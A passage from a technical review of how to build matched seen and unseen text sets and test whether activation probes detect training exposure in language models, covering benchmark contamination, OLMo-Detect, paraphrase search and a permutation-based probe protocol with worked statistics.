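The project used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100 processors. The models and data are public, so a researcher can probe them with little computing. But the models are small by current standards, and the copy counts do not carry over to models with more training data. For the same number of copies, the model trained on 500 billion tokens generally memorized a text less strongly than the one trained on 100 billion. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion.

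Fine-tuning an existing model on a random half of a new set, as Liu and colleagues did for their proxy model, takes less compute than pretraining one. The assignment is still random, but fine-tuning may affect the model's activations differently than pretraining does.

For a truth probe, the researcher should assign true and false statements separately, so that exposure does not correlate with the label. Many copies of a false statement might also lead the model to treat it as true, as Slocum and colleagues' false documents did. Using fewer copies reduces this risk but makes any effect of exposure harder to detect.

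### Reserved halves and commissioned twins

Researchers who cannot train a model can still randomise by writing a new dataset, publishing a random half and keeping the other half private. If a later model trains on the published half, the two halves provide a fair comparison. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related benchmark, RL-MIA, whose makers added half of the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics contests directly to a model's reinforcement-learning data and held back the rest. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so even a random split could easily leave one half harder than the other.

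The main drawback is that researchers do not control what developers train on, and careful developers try to remove known benchmarks. Training on one half may also improve performance on the other, as it did in Wang and colleagues' reasoning models. But in Hubble, inserted test questions brought little or no improvement on unseen questions from the same tests. Wang and colleagues' models trained on full worked solutions, which may explain the difference.

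New expert-written questions are also expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts, cost over $120,000. Simple true and false statements about cities would cost far less.

Once a benchmark is public, it is too late to reserve half of it. The alternative is to commission a matched twin, as Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did with GSM1k. They built it in three stages:

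1. They showed each writer three GSM8K problems of similar estimated difficulty and asked for a new problem with the same number of solution steps. The writers used no language models.
2. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded it if the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 survived this stage and 1,375 also passed a general quality audit.
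3. They dropped another 170 problems so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K. This left 1,205.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems by showing them four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and paying them for finding the odd one out. People succeeded in 21.83 per cent of 1,205 attempts. Guessing would succeed in 20 per cent, so the difference could well be chance. In a separate test, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. This is weaker evidence that the sets are comparable, because neither model is good at mathematics.

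Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The drop was most consistent in the Phi and Mistral families, while the strongest models of the time showed little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, which fits partial memorization. But Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved over half of the new problems, so its ability to solve them did not come only from having seen GSM8K.

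A researcher could run a skill probe the same way on both sets, but should first train a blind baseline on them, because a classifier may detect differences that people miss. Newer models may also have trained on an older twin such as GSM1k, which Zhang and colleagues promised to publish by June 2025 at the latest. They kept back a few extra problems in case the main set leaked while they were testing commercial models, and other dataset builders could do the same.

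### Held-out splits and OLMo-Detect

Some open corpora include a portion that the developers held out of training. If they chose it at random, it closely resembles the training portion but contains many near-copies of training documents. Shi and colleagues point out that in MIMIR, even after the light filter, the average overlap with the training data stayed above 30 per cent for every type of text measured. A stricter filter removes these near-copies but selects for unusual texts, as it may have done in LUMIA's test on PubMed papers.

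Shi and colleagues' solution was to filter strictly and then match the sets again. They published OLMo-Detect in October 2026. It is based on OLMo 2, whose training data are public from pretraining through to the final fine-tuning, and covers nine types of text. They built each pair of sets as follows:

1. **Same source.** They took unseen candidates from the source of the training data, either from an official held-out file or from documents that OLMo 2's developers had left out.
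2. **Similar quality.** Where the developers had kept only documents above a quality threshold, the rejected ones would have been worse on average. Shi and colleagues therefore took unseen candidates from just below the threshold and seen ones from just above it. The average quality scores of the selected web pages were 0.01809 and 0.01811.
3. **Little overlap.** They split each candidate into all its sequences of 13 tokens, $G$, and computed the share that occurs anywhere in the training data:

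$$\eta = \frac{|\{g \in G : \text{count}(g) > 0\}|}{|G|}$$

They rejected the candidate if $\eta$ was 20 per cent or more. For example, a passage of 112 tokens has 100 such sequences, so it would be accepted with 15 matches and rejected with 20.

4. **Similar dates and vocabulary.** They then chose the same number of seen documents, with nearly the same total length, so as to minimise

$$\text{JSD}(p_{\text{seen}},\, p_{\text{unseen}}) + \frac{|\mu_{\text{seen}}-\mu_{\text{unseen}}| + |\sigma_{\text{seen}}-\sigma_{\text{unseen}}|}{\sigma_{\text{unseen}}}$$

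The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the token frequencies of the two sets differ, from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for sets with no tokens in common. The other term compares the average and spread of the documents' dates, and Shi and colleagues left it out where they had no dates. A program started with a random selection of seen documents and tried ten million swaps. It kept swaps that improved the match and occasionally accepted a worse one, so that it wouldn't stop at a selection that no single swap could improve.

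The result passed two checks. On average, 5.31 per cent of an unseen text's 13-token sequences occurred in the training data, and no type of text averaged more than 9.31 per cent. A bag-of-words classifier for separating seen from unseen texts had an average AUC of 0.50, with a range of 0.48 to 0.52 across types. The same kind of classifier had separated WikiMIA's two sets almost perfectly.

Strict filtering and matching also reduce the number of usable documents. Shi and colleagues had to leave out arXiv and Algebraic Stack, a collection of mathematical proofs and code, because no unseen candidates from either source passed the overlap filter. They also decided against matching on more features, because each one would leave fewer documents to choose from.

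In a test of 18 membership inference methods, the best reached an average AUC of only 0.68. Much of that success came from mathematics datasets. The more effective methods averaged 0.88 on GSM8K problems but between 0.50 and 0.64 on web pages, papers, code, forum posts and chats.

To test how much the matching mattered, Shi and colleagues replaced the matched seen documents with randomly chosen ones. This changed the AUC of individual methods by up to 0.42, raising some and lowering others. On mathematical web pages, the AUC of plain perplexity rose by 0.29, while that of a method that adjusts for how well the text compresses fell by 0.31. A researcher therefore cannot correct for a poor match by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

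The 18 methods rely mainly on the model's output, such as token probabilities, and none probes activations. Activation probes might therefore score above 0.68. OLMo-Detect would be a good test for memTrace and AttenMIA, which scored much higher on less carefully matched sets.

The sets are small for probing. The web-page set, for instance, has 150 seen and 150 unseen pages, and at that size chance alone typically moves an AUC by about 0.03. Another possible problem is that Shi and colleagues applied the overlap filter only to the unseen texts. Those texts therefore contain few long stock phrases, such as licence terms or famous quotations, while the seen texts may contain more. A bag-of-words classifier ignores word order and could miss this difference, but a language model would find the stock phrases easy to predict. Applying the same filter to the seen texts, and counting only matches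 in other documents, would remove the imbalance.

### Invented subjects and post-cutoff text

Inventing subjects is an easy way to make sure the facts are new as well as the wording. Dies and colleagues did this with made-up cities such as Norminsk. Wei and colleagues generated biographies for Hubble with a program that drew details such as nationality and birthplace from a public database and picked a name to suit the nationality. Sun and colleagues used RepliQA, a set of questions about fictional people and places, because it came out in December 2024, too late for the models they studied. Newer models may have trained on it, so it is safer to generate new names for each study.

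The weakness of this method is that a made-up city is also unfamiliar. The comparison is therefore much better when both sets have invented subjects. In Hubble, the training data included only some of the biographies, so the seen and unseen people are equally artificial.

Post-cutoff text is the easiest to collect but the hardest to match to the training text, since a classifier can often recognise the period from the words alone, as Das and colleagues showed. It is more useful in a stronger method, which inserts a random selection of new passages into the training data and holds out the rest. Some of the passages that Wei and colleagues used this way came from Wikipedia articles about events after their web corpus ended. Because all of these passages were new and were assigned at random, their dates could not reveal which ones the model had seen.

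### What exact-match search misses

Which texts an overlap filter catches depends on the length of the sequence it searches for. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) compared several overlap measures on 13 benchmarks and 7 models. They judged each measure by how much higher a model's accuracy was on the whole benchmark than on the items the measure marked as clean. Measures missed contamination that affected scores when they searched for sequences longer than 8 tokens or ignored sequences that were rare in the training data. The length of the longest match was a better indicator of contamination than the total of all matches. OLMo-Detect's 13-token rule may therefore let through some texts with short but important overlaps.

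The rule can fail completely for truth probes. The statement "The city of Paris is in France." has eight tokens, so it contains no 13-token sequence and would always pass. Researchers should search for the complete statement instead. They should also search for documents that mention both the city and the country, to check whether the fact itself is new to the model.

A search for exact wording will not find a paraphrase. The problem about the baker could appear in the training data as "Twelve trays hold eight rolls apiece, and customers buy fifty", which shares no long sequence with the original but has the same answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a recent family of open models, describes a search of the training data for 8-token matches with benchmarks, and acknowledges that this cannot find paraphrased or translated items. Such items seem to be common. *Soft Contamination Means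 Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that most of the benchmark items it examined had at least one training document with the same meaning, and that standard filters removed few of those documents.

Training a model on translated test questions can raise its scores on the originals. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models heavily on translated test sets. The models then scored higher on the original questions, and existing detection methods missed the contamination. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), four models all improved on the English MMLU after training on Arabic translations of its questions.

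The evidence on paraphrases is more mixed. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded biographies, and these models could still supply personal details when asked in new ways. At high copy counts, the larger of these models could recall details from a name alone better than the model trained on exact copies. But models trained on reworded MMLU questions failed to answer the originals. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, found that training GPT-2 Large on other examples of a task often helped as much as training it on the test items. A higher score after exposure may therefore come from practice with the task.

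To find paraphrases, researchers can convert each item and each training document into a vector that represents its meaning, retrieve the documents closest to each item, and have a person or a strong model check whether any are paraphrases. This takes a lot of computation for a large corpus, and it misses any paraphrase that is not among the documents checked.

Rewriting a benchmark does not make it unseen. Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of rewriting benchmarks, including synonyms, translation and new questions based on the old ones. They fine-tuned 10 models on five benchmarks and checked, question by question, whether the fine-tuning changed the models' results on the rewritten versions. No method resisted contamination significantly better on all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged. A reworded statement can therefore test whether the exact wording matters, but it cannot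 replace a statement the model has never seen in any form.

### When the training corpus is closed

Many models have public weights but secret training data, so researchers can run probes on them but cannot check which texts they were trained on. With these models, it is easier to get items the model has not seen than items it is known to have seen. Researchers can write new items and run the model on a private computer, so that the items never reach a developer.

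Showing that the model saw an item is harder. A completion test can confirm it only for strongly memorized items. Public web archives provide indirect evidence. For *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile and three web crawls from early 2025. They found a non-trivial number of test items from 12 of 24 common benchmarks in this text, and the share of items found reached 40 per cent for SQuAD, a reading test. If an item was already on many web pages when a developer collected its training data, the model probably saw it. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that the model did not see the item, since the developer may have used other sources.

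Detection methods cannot fill this gap. Sun and colleagues kept only models that showed no contamination under three detection methods. One was Min-K%, which is based on the least likely tokens in a text. On Hubble's largest model, its AUC was only 0.53 to 0.54 for texts that appeared once in the training data. A model that passes such a test may still have seen the items once or twice.

When a model's training corpus is closed, researchers should describe the older set as "probably seen" and repeat the experiment on a model with public training data. If the probe's scores show the same pattern on that model, exposure becomes a more likely explanation for both results.

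### Separating the wording from the facts

Even with good matching, seen statements may be about better-known facts than unseen ones. Rewording both sets helps to separate the effect of the exact wording from the effect of the facts. Suppose a truth probe has these AUCs:

| | Original wording | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seen statements** | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| **Unseen statements** | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

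The probe scores 0.08 higher on seen statements than on unseen ones in the original wording. But some of that difference may come from easier facts, and it would be wrong to attribute all of it to exposure. It would also be wrong to attribute the whole 0.07 drop on the seen statements to lost recall, because rewording lowers the score on unseen statements too. The advantage specific to seen wording is the difference between the two drops:

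$$(0.95 - 0.88) - (0.87 - 0.85) = 0.05$$

The seen statements keep an advantage of 0.03 after rewording. This could be because they state better-known facts, because the model saw the same facts worded differently in training, or because the sets still differ in some other way.

Whether the 0.05 is distinguishable from chance depends on the number of statements. With 200 true and 200 false statements in each of the four cells, a common approximation gives the AUCs standard errors of 0.0113, 0.0175, 0.0181 and 0.0194. If the cells are independent, the standard error of the result is

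$$\sqrt{0.0113^2 + 0.0175^2 + 0.0181^2 + 0.0194^2} \approx 0.034$$

The 95 per cent interval then runs from about −0.02 to 0.12, so the experiment cannot rule out zero. With 500 true and 500 false statements per cell, the standard error falls to 0.021 and the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.09, which excludes zero. Even an experiment of this size would miss a true advantage of 0.05 about a third of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the experiment needs roughly 700 true and 700 false statements per cell.

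The cells are independent only if each contains different statements. If the reworded cells contain the same statements as the original cells, the calculation must account for the pairing, for example by repeatedly resampling the statements and keeping each one with its rewordings. Pairing usually makes the estimate more precise, because a hard fact tends to be hard in both versions.

The comparison also assumes that rewording damages both sets equally. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by taking pairs of sentences with the same meaning and choosing at random which version would go into the training data. Neither version is therefore the "original", and any difference in how natural they sound averages out. A researcher could do the same with true and false statements.

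### A short build procedure

1. Decide whether the wording, the facts or the subjects should be new to the model, and choose the strongest construction that the budget allows.
2. Write true and false statements about the same subjects, with equal numbers of each in the seen and unseen sets.
3. Assign statements to the two sets at random if possible. Otherwise, take both sets from the same source and match them on date, length, difficulty and vocabulary.
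4. Search the training data for complete statements, shared sequences of about 8 tokens and close paraphrases. Remove unseen statements that have matches, but ignore sequences that come only from a shared template.
5. Match the sets again after filtering and train a blind baseline on them. If its AUC is clearly above 0.5, which a permutation test can establish, improve the match before running the probe.
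6. Reword both sets by the same method, and have someone check that every statement is still true or false as labelled.
7. Choose the number of statements from the smallest effect that would matter, and keep all versions of a statement on the same side of the split between probe training and testing.
8. Choose the probe's layer on separate data, keep some statements private for later models, and record when any of the others become public.

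## Testing whether a probe found exposure or a difference in the texts

A blind baseline near 0.5 shows only that one classifier could not tell the seen texts from the unseen ones. A probe uses richer information about the texts, so it might still separate them without detecting exposure. In August 2026, Braun published a protocol for distinguishing exposure from a difference in the texts. Its main step is to train the same kind of probe on two groups of texts that are both new to the model, then compare the original probe's accuracy with this one's. On small models, Braun found no clear sign of exposure wherever the sets were well matched, even for questions that one model had trained on 50 times.

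### The protocol

A researcher who suspects that a model trained on a benchmark needs a suspect set of benchmark items and a reference set, twice as large, of items that the model has not seen. The test has seven steps:

1. Make sure that the two sets are exchangeable, ideally by assigning items at random before training. No later step can make up for a badly matched reference set.
2. Train a blind baseline on word embeddings, character sequences, simple features such as length and punctuation, and the text's probabilities under an unrelated model. If it separates the sets, stop without a verdict.
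3. Run the model on the suspect items and an equal number of reference items, and record the activation at the last token before the answer in every layer. Train a probe at each layer to tell the two groups apart, and score every item with a probe that did not train on it.
4. Split the reference set into two halves by some surface feature of the text, and train probes to tell these halves apart. This is the placebo comparison. The model has seen neither half, so any accuracy above chance comes from the texts. Choose a split whose halves are about as easy to separate at layer 0, the word embeddings, as the real sets are.
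5. Combine the accuracies from steps 3 and 4 into one number, $T$.
6. Shuffle the "suspect" and "reference" labels, refit the probes and recompute the statistic, many times over. The share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels gives the p-value.
7. Repeat the placebo comparison with at least eight random splits, and add the resulting variance to the spread of the shuffled scores.

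The statistic in step 5 is

$$T = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \left(\text{BA}_\ell - \text{BA}^{\text{plc}}_\ell\right), \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 0$$

where $\text{BA}_\ell$ is the probe's balanced accuracy at layer $\ell$, the average of its accuracy on suspect items and its accuracy on reference items. $\text{BA}^{\text{plc}}_\ell$ is the accuracy of the placebo probe at the same layer. The weights $w_\ell$ rise with depth and add up to zero, so $T$ is positive when accuracy climbs more steeply from early to late layers in the real comparison than in the placebo. Differences in wording are already present in the word embeddings, whereas any effect of memory should appear only as the model processes the text.

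Suppose a model has three layers with weights −1, 0 and 1. The probe's accuracies are 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70 in the real comparison and 0.60, 0.63 and 0.66 in the placebo. From the first layer to the third, accuracy rises by 0.10 in the real comparison and by 0.06 in the placebo, so $T$ is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04.

With $B$ shuffles, and $T^{(b)}$ for the score from shuffle $b$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T\}}{1 + B}$$

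Refitting every probe thousands of times would normally be slow, so Braun uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Its predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so each shuffle of the labels needs only a new multiplication. In one timing test, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours for ordinary refitting.

### Reading activations before the answer

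The rule in step 3 matters most for benchmark questions. In the problem about the baker who has 46 rolls left, if the researcher records the activation after the model has processed "46", it can reflect how well the answer matches the model's prediction. A probe can then separate the sets by how often the model predicts the answer correctly.

If the suspect questions happen to be slightly easier than the comparison questions, the probe will separate the two sets even though the model trained on neither. Even if both sets are equally hard, a model that trained on the suspect questions will get more of them right, and the probe may detect only that difference in accuracy. The researcher already knew the score was high and wanted to find out whether contamination explains it, so such a probe adds no independent evidence.

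Braun makes this objection to Liu and colleagues' probe, which read the activation after the complete text and a question about whether the statement was correct. Readings from after the answer can still be a useful check. If the probe does much better on them than on readings from before the answer, it has probably found competence rather than familiarity.

Reading the activation earlier reduces the problem but does not remove it. By the question mark, a model may already have calculated or retrieved 46, and the activation may reflect the model's confidence in that answer. So the suspect and reference questions still need to be equally difficult.

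### Why simpler statistics fail

Braun tested the procedure on activations from two simulators with no exposure effect, so every positive result was false. A test at the usual 5 per cent level should give a false positive rate of 0.05. The first simulator generated each layer independently, while the second added each layer to the last, as a real model does. The table compares Braun's choices with simpler ones, using results from the first simulator.

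| Simpler choice | False positive rate | Rate with Braun's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Use the probe's largest lead over the blind baseline | 0.03 with 96 text features, 0.53 with 400, 0.99 with 1,200 | 0.00–0.03 |
| Assume that differences in the texts are equally visible at every layer | 0.02 if they are, 0.28 or 0.72 if they grow by 25 or 50 per cent with depth | 0.05–0.08 |
| Resample the items but keep the fitted probe | Up to 0.09 | 0.02–0.03 |
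| Use a placebo with half as many items | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The most natural approach, shown in the first row, is to subtract the blind baseline's accuracy from the probe's. But a classifier with more features needs more data to find the right direction. When Braun raised the number of features from 96 to 1,200 and kept the number of items fixed, the baseline's accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57. The probe's lead over the baseline therefore grew, even though the texts were no more alike. Subtracting the same baseline from every layer's accuracy also has no effect on $T$, because the weights in $T$ add up to zero.

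The second row shows why the placebo is necessary. If the difference between the texts becomes easier to decode in deeper layers, the probe's accuracy will rise even without exposure. In the second simulator, accuracy instead fell from 0.754 at the embeddings to 0.657 at the last layer. An uncorrected contrast gave no false positives there, but it also had no power to detect a real effect.

In the third row, resampling the items shows how much a fixed probe's score varies between sets of items. Refitting the probe also includes the variation that comes from training it. The reference set is double-sized because of the fourth row, since training a probe on fewer items changes its accuracy at each layer.

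Braun's own false-positive rates are not exactly 0.05 either. The highest, 0.083, is five false positives in 60 simulations, where a rate of 0.05 would average three. The test detected a simulated effect about 80 per cent of the time when accuracy rose by one to two percentage points between the embeddings and the best layer. With a surface feature that only loosely tracked the difference between the texts, the detection rate fell from 0.83 to 0.45, but false positives did not increase.

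### Results on real models

Braun then ran ten comparisons on four models: two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and two models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

| Model and texts | Blind baseline's accuracy | $T$ | p, ignoring the placebo's variance | p, including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, WikiMIA | 0.856 | +0.036 | No verdict | |
| Pythia-410M, WikiMIA | 0.855 | +0.046 | No verdict | |
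| Pythia-160M, GitHub code from the Pile | 0.490 | −0.022 | 1.00 | |
| Pythia-410M, GitHub code from the Pile | 0.494 | −0.011 | 0.96 | |
| Pythia-160M, Wikipedia text from the Pile | 0.517 | −0.011 | 0.94 | |
| Pythia-410M, Wikipedia text from the Pile | 0.521 | −0.010 | 0.94 | |
| 1.4B model, PIQA seen 50 times, whole record | 0.515 | +0.004 | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 1.4B model, PIQA seen 50 times, question only | 0.508 | +0.005 | 0.080 | 0.221 |
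| 1.4B model, PIQA seen 7 times, whole record | 0.514 | +0.011 | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 1.4B model, PIQA seen 7 times, question only | 0.509 | −0.005 | 0.909 | 0.803 |

On WikiMIA, the blind baseline was correct about 86 per cent of the time, consistent with Das and colleagues' finding that dates and vocabulary reveal which set a text belongs to. $T$ was positive and nominally significant for both models, which may well have trained on the older articles. But the six-year gap could produce the same result, so Braun draws no conclusion. The placebo accuracies also varied by up to 29 percentage points across the layers, so an assumption of equal visibility would have failed badly on this benchmark.

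The four Pile comparisons were between random portions that Pythia had trained on and random portions that the Pile's makers had held out. The blind baseline performed at chance, and Braun found no exposure effect. This is unsurprising, because the models saw most of these texts about once. However, all four p-values are at least 0.94, which is oddly high. If there were no effect and the test were well calibrated, they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The uncorrected contrasts were already slightly negative, and subtracting the placebo pushed them lower. Sorting unseen texts by almost any surface feature makes the two halves differ a little, so the placebo may overcorrect when the real sets do not differ. Such a bias would help prevent false positives, but it could also hide a weak effect.

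The comparisons on PIQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday physical tasks, are more informative. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, with benchmark questions deliberately mixed in. One model's training data contained 50 copies of 1,000 of PIQA's roughly 3,000 test questions, and a second model's contained 7 copies of the same questions. Because the 1,000 questions were chosen at random, Braun could use the others as an exchangeable reference set. Liu and colleagues had tested their probe on models from the same project, but only on questions that appeared once or twice.

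Only one of the four PIQA results looked significant, with $p = 0.0075$. It came from the model that had seen the questions 7 times, although 50 copies should have a stronger effect than 7. With the same model and questions, reading only the question gave a $T$ of the opposite sign. The contrast was not significant until Braun subtracted the placebo, so the apparent effect came from the correction.

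The placebo depends on a random split, so the correction varies from split to split. Across eight splits, the standard deviation of the correction was 1.31 times that of the shuffled scores. The combined standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{1 + 1.31^2} \approx 1.65$ times the one used for the original p-value. If the scores are roughly normal, a p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to 2.43 standard deviations. Dividing by 1.65 gives 1.47, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, close to the 0.0745 that Braun reports.

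This problem did not appear in the simulations because Braun split the simulated texts by a feature closely related to the difference between them. On real text, nobody knows that feature, so the split is much more arbitrary. In the four PIQA comparisons, the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled scores. To reach significance, an effect must therefore be about 1.6 to 1.9 times as large as under the original test.

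These results come from a single author, one benchmark with known exposure, and models that are small by current standards. They make a large, depth-dependent exposure signal in the PIQA activations unlikely but do not rule out a small one. A linear probe could also miss a signal in another form or at another token.

### Why heavily copied passages gave a different result

In contrast, Rupa and Andy found a positive memorization gap in every pretrained model they tested. At least four things could explain the difference.

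Rupa and Andy's main passages included software licences, which probably occur thousands of times in the training data. They also kept only passages that the model predicted well, whereas Braun counted every inserted question as seen, whether or not the model had memorized it.

Repetition clearly affects a model's output. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with extra documents inserted. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The control was the original model, trained on the same data without the insertions.

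A single exposure raised a new document's average log-probability by 0.022 per token relative to its partner, a small effect equivalent to making each token about 2 per cent more likely. For scientific papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. By comparing with the control model, Banaei and colleagues could detect most papers after four to eight exposures while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unseen ones. Without a comparison model, standard methods stayed close to chance after one exposure. Probes like Braun's also lack a comparison model, so normal differences between texts could easily hide a small effect.

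But Braun found no clear effect after 50 copies, which should be enough to produce one. Oren and colleagues had already shown that their model learned from the PIQA questions. Their test assumes that a model that has never seen a benchmark file should not assign a higher probability to the published order of its questions than to a shuffled one. For the 50-copy PIQA set, the p-value was too small for their software to represent, and they list it as $10^{-38}$. In further tests, they could usually detect a benchmark from about four copies.

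Their test pools about 1,000 questions and can succeed because the model learned the order of the questions. The probe is applied to each question alone, and the model may represent a single question in much the same way whether or not it appeared in training. But Wei and colleagues found that even one copy of a PIQA question in training raised accuracy on that question in Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens. Fifty copies in a corpus a fifth of that size should have a much larger effect, although the models differ in other ways. Too few repetitions therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole null result.

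The number of copies is also a poor measure of exposure on its own. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) counted how often sentences from six novels appear in OLMo 2's pretraining data. With OLMo 2 1B, low loss was no better at identifying sentences with 100 to 999 copies (AUC 0.57) than those with 1 to 9 copies (0.66). It worked much better on a small group of famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies (0.83). These lines are also common in other corpora, so the higher AUC could be due to either exposure or fame.

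OLMo 2 1B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so 1,000 copies of a text amount to one copy per 4 billion tokens. The PIQA questions with 50 copies were about ten times as concentrated. Banaei and colleagues' documents also appeared near the end of pretraining, so the model had less time to forget them. Both differences could help explain why Banaei and colleagues found a clear effect of repetition at much lower counts.

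**Rewritten controls.** Rupa and Andy compared famous passages with rewritten versions, while Braun compared original questions with other original questions. Rewriting can create a difference that looks like memory. Nik Khah changed one word in each of 92 sentences from novels, for example from "house" to "cottage", and checked that the new sentences did not occur in the training data. The models gave the original a higher probability in over 90 per cent of cases. The difference was about 0.4 in log-probability per token, which makes the original's tokens about 1.5 times as likely on average.

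The preference was about the same whether the original appeared once in the training data or a hundred times, so it probably reflects the author's choice of words rather than the model's memory of the sentence. Above about 1,000 copies, the preference grew with the size of the model, as memorization would, but Nik Khah could test this on only 12 sentences.

Rupa and Andy's comparison between two rewordings does not remove this effect. Both texts are rewritten, so the comparison does not measure how easily a probe separates a natural text from an unnatural one. Rewriting cannot explain all their results, however, because their probe also separated well-predicted from badly predicted Pile documents, which had not been rewritten.

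Rupa and Andy measured the gap in the probe's accuracy at each layer, whereas Braun's $T$ responds only to how accuracy changes with depth. An effect of the same size at every layer would raise Rupa and Andy's average gap but leave $T$ at zero.

This difference does not explain Rupa and Andy's positive result. On Pythia-70M, their gap rose from 0.06 at the embeddings to 0.54 at the last layer, so a statistic like Braun's would also have been strongly positive. It would have been negative for their untrained network, whose gap shrank with depth, and in this respect it would have improved their analysis.

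The choice of statistic might explain why Braun missed a weaker effect. A signal that appears in the early layers and then fades could have a $T$ of zero or less. The placebo was also largely unnecessary for the PIQA questions. The model saw a random subset of them, so any reliable accuracy above 0.5 would be evidence of exposure. A permutation test on the accuracy, with the choice of layer repeated in every shuffle, would avoid the extra variance and could be more sensitive.

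**Reading position.** Rupa and Andy read the activation at the end of each passage. Half of Braun's PIQA comparisons stopped after the question, which averages about 7 words, and the other half used the whole record, which averages about 44. Neither half showed a clear effect. A model may need more than 7 words to recognise a question it has seen, but stopping too early cannot explain the null results from whole records. Reading only one token might explain all of the null results if the effect of exposure is concentrated in a few distinctive words.

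Of the four explanations, the choice of texts and controls seems most likely to be a major cause. Rupa and Andy's memorized texts differed from their controls in wording or predictability, whereas the PIQA questions the model saw were chosen at random.

However, Rupa and Andy also trained a small network to recite planted strings, and a probe recognised strings left out of the probe's own training. Fame cannot explain that result, so strong memorization may leave a trace that a probe can detect in at least some models.

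### An experiment to decide between the explanations

The Hubble models make it possible to test all four explanations, because PIQA questions are among the texts that Wei and colleagues inserted at random. The experiment would work as follows:

1. For each copy count, train probes at every layer to separate the seen items from those with zero copies, and test them on other items.
2. Rewrite the seen and zero-copy items by the same method, and train further probes to separate originals from rewrites.
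3. Read the activations at the end of the question, at the end of the full text, and as an average over all tokens.
4. Report both the accuracy at each layer and the change in accuracy with depth.
5. Repeat everything on the matching standard model, which trained on none of the inserted texts.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Too few repetitions | Probes cannot separate seen from unseen originals at low copy counts, but can at 64 or 256 copies. |
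| Rewritten controls | Probes separate originals from rewrites even at zero copies and in the standard model, but cannot separate seen from unseen originals. |
| Level and depth profile | Accuracy on seen and unseen originals is above 0.5, but changes little with depth. |
| Reading position | Probes succeed at the end of the full text or on the average of all tokens, but not at the end of the question. |

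The design can also show when more than one explanation is partly right. For example, if probes separate originals from rewrites 70 per cent of the time at zero training copies and 90 per cent at 256, rewriting accounts for the first 20 points above chance and exposure for the next 20. It also helps to rank the same items by the model's loss. If loss separates seen from unseen items and the probe does not, the model has memorized the seen items in a way that the probe cannot detect.

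The main practical limit is the number of items, because Wei and colleagues assigned fewer texts to the highest copy counts. With 200 seen and 200 unseen items, chance typically moves accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, so an effect of one or two points would be undetectable. Pooling several types of text would help, as long as each type has both seen and unseen items.

Braun plans a related experiment that would continue training two small Pythia models with questions inserted up to 32 times, to find the detection floor, the smallest number of copies that the test can reliably detect. The plan also includes paraphrases and source documents, which would show whether a probe responds to more than the exact wording. But Braun has already found no clear effect at 50 copies, so Hubble's higher counts would be more useful for explaining that result.

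Once Banaei and colleagues release their models, researchers could also test whether a probe's scores change after a document is inserted into training. The team saved 24 checkpoints during training, and each inserted document has an unseen partner from the same source. The partners are needed because training on some scientific papers also made papers that were never inserted more predictable, by 0.042 per token. For documents inserted early, at most 21 per cent of the peak effect on log-probability remained at the end of the run. If a probe's scores for these documents rose after insertion and then faded, while their partners' scores did not, exposure would be a much more convincing explanation than any fixed difference between the texts.
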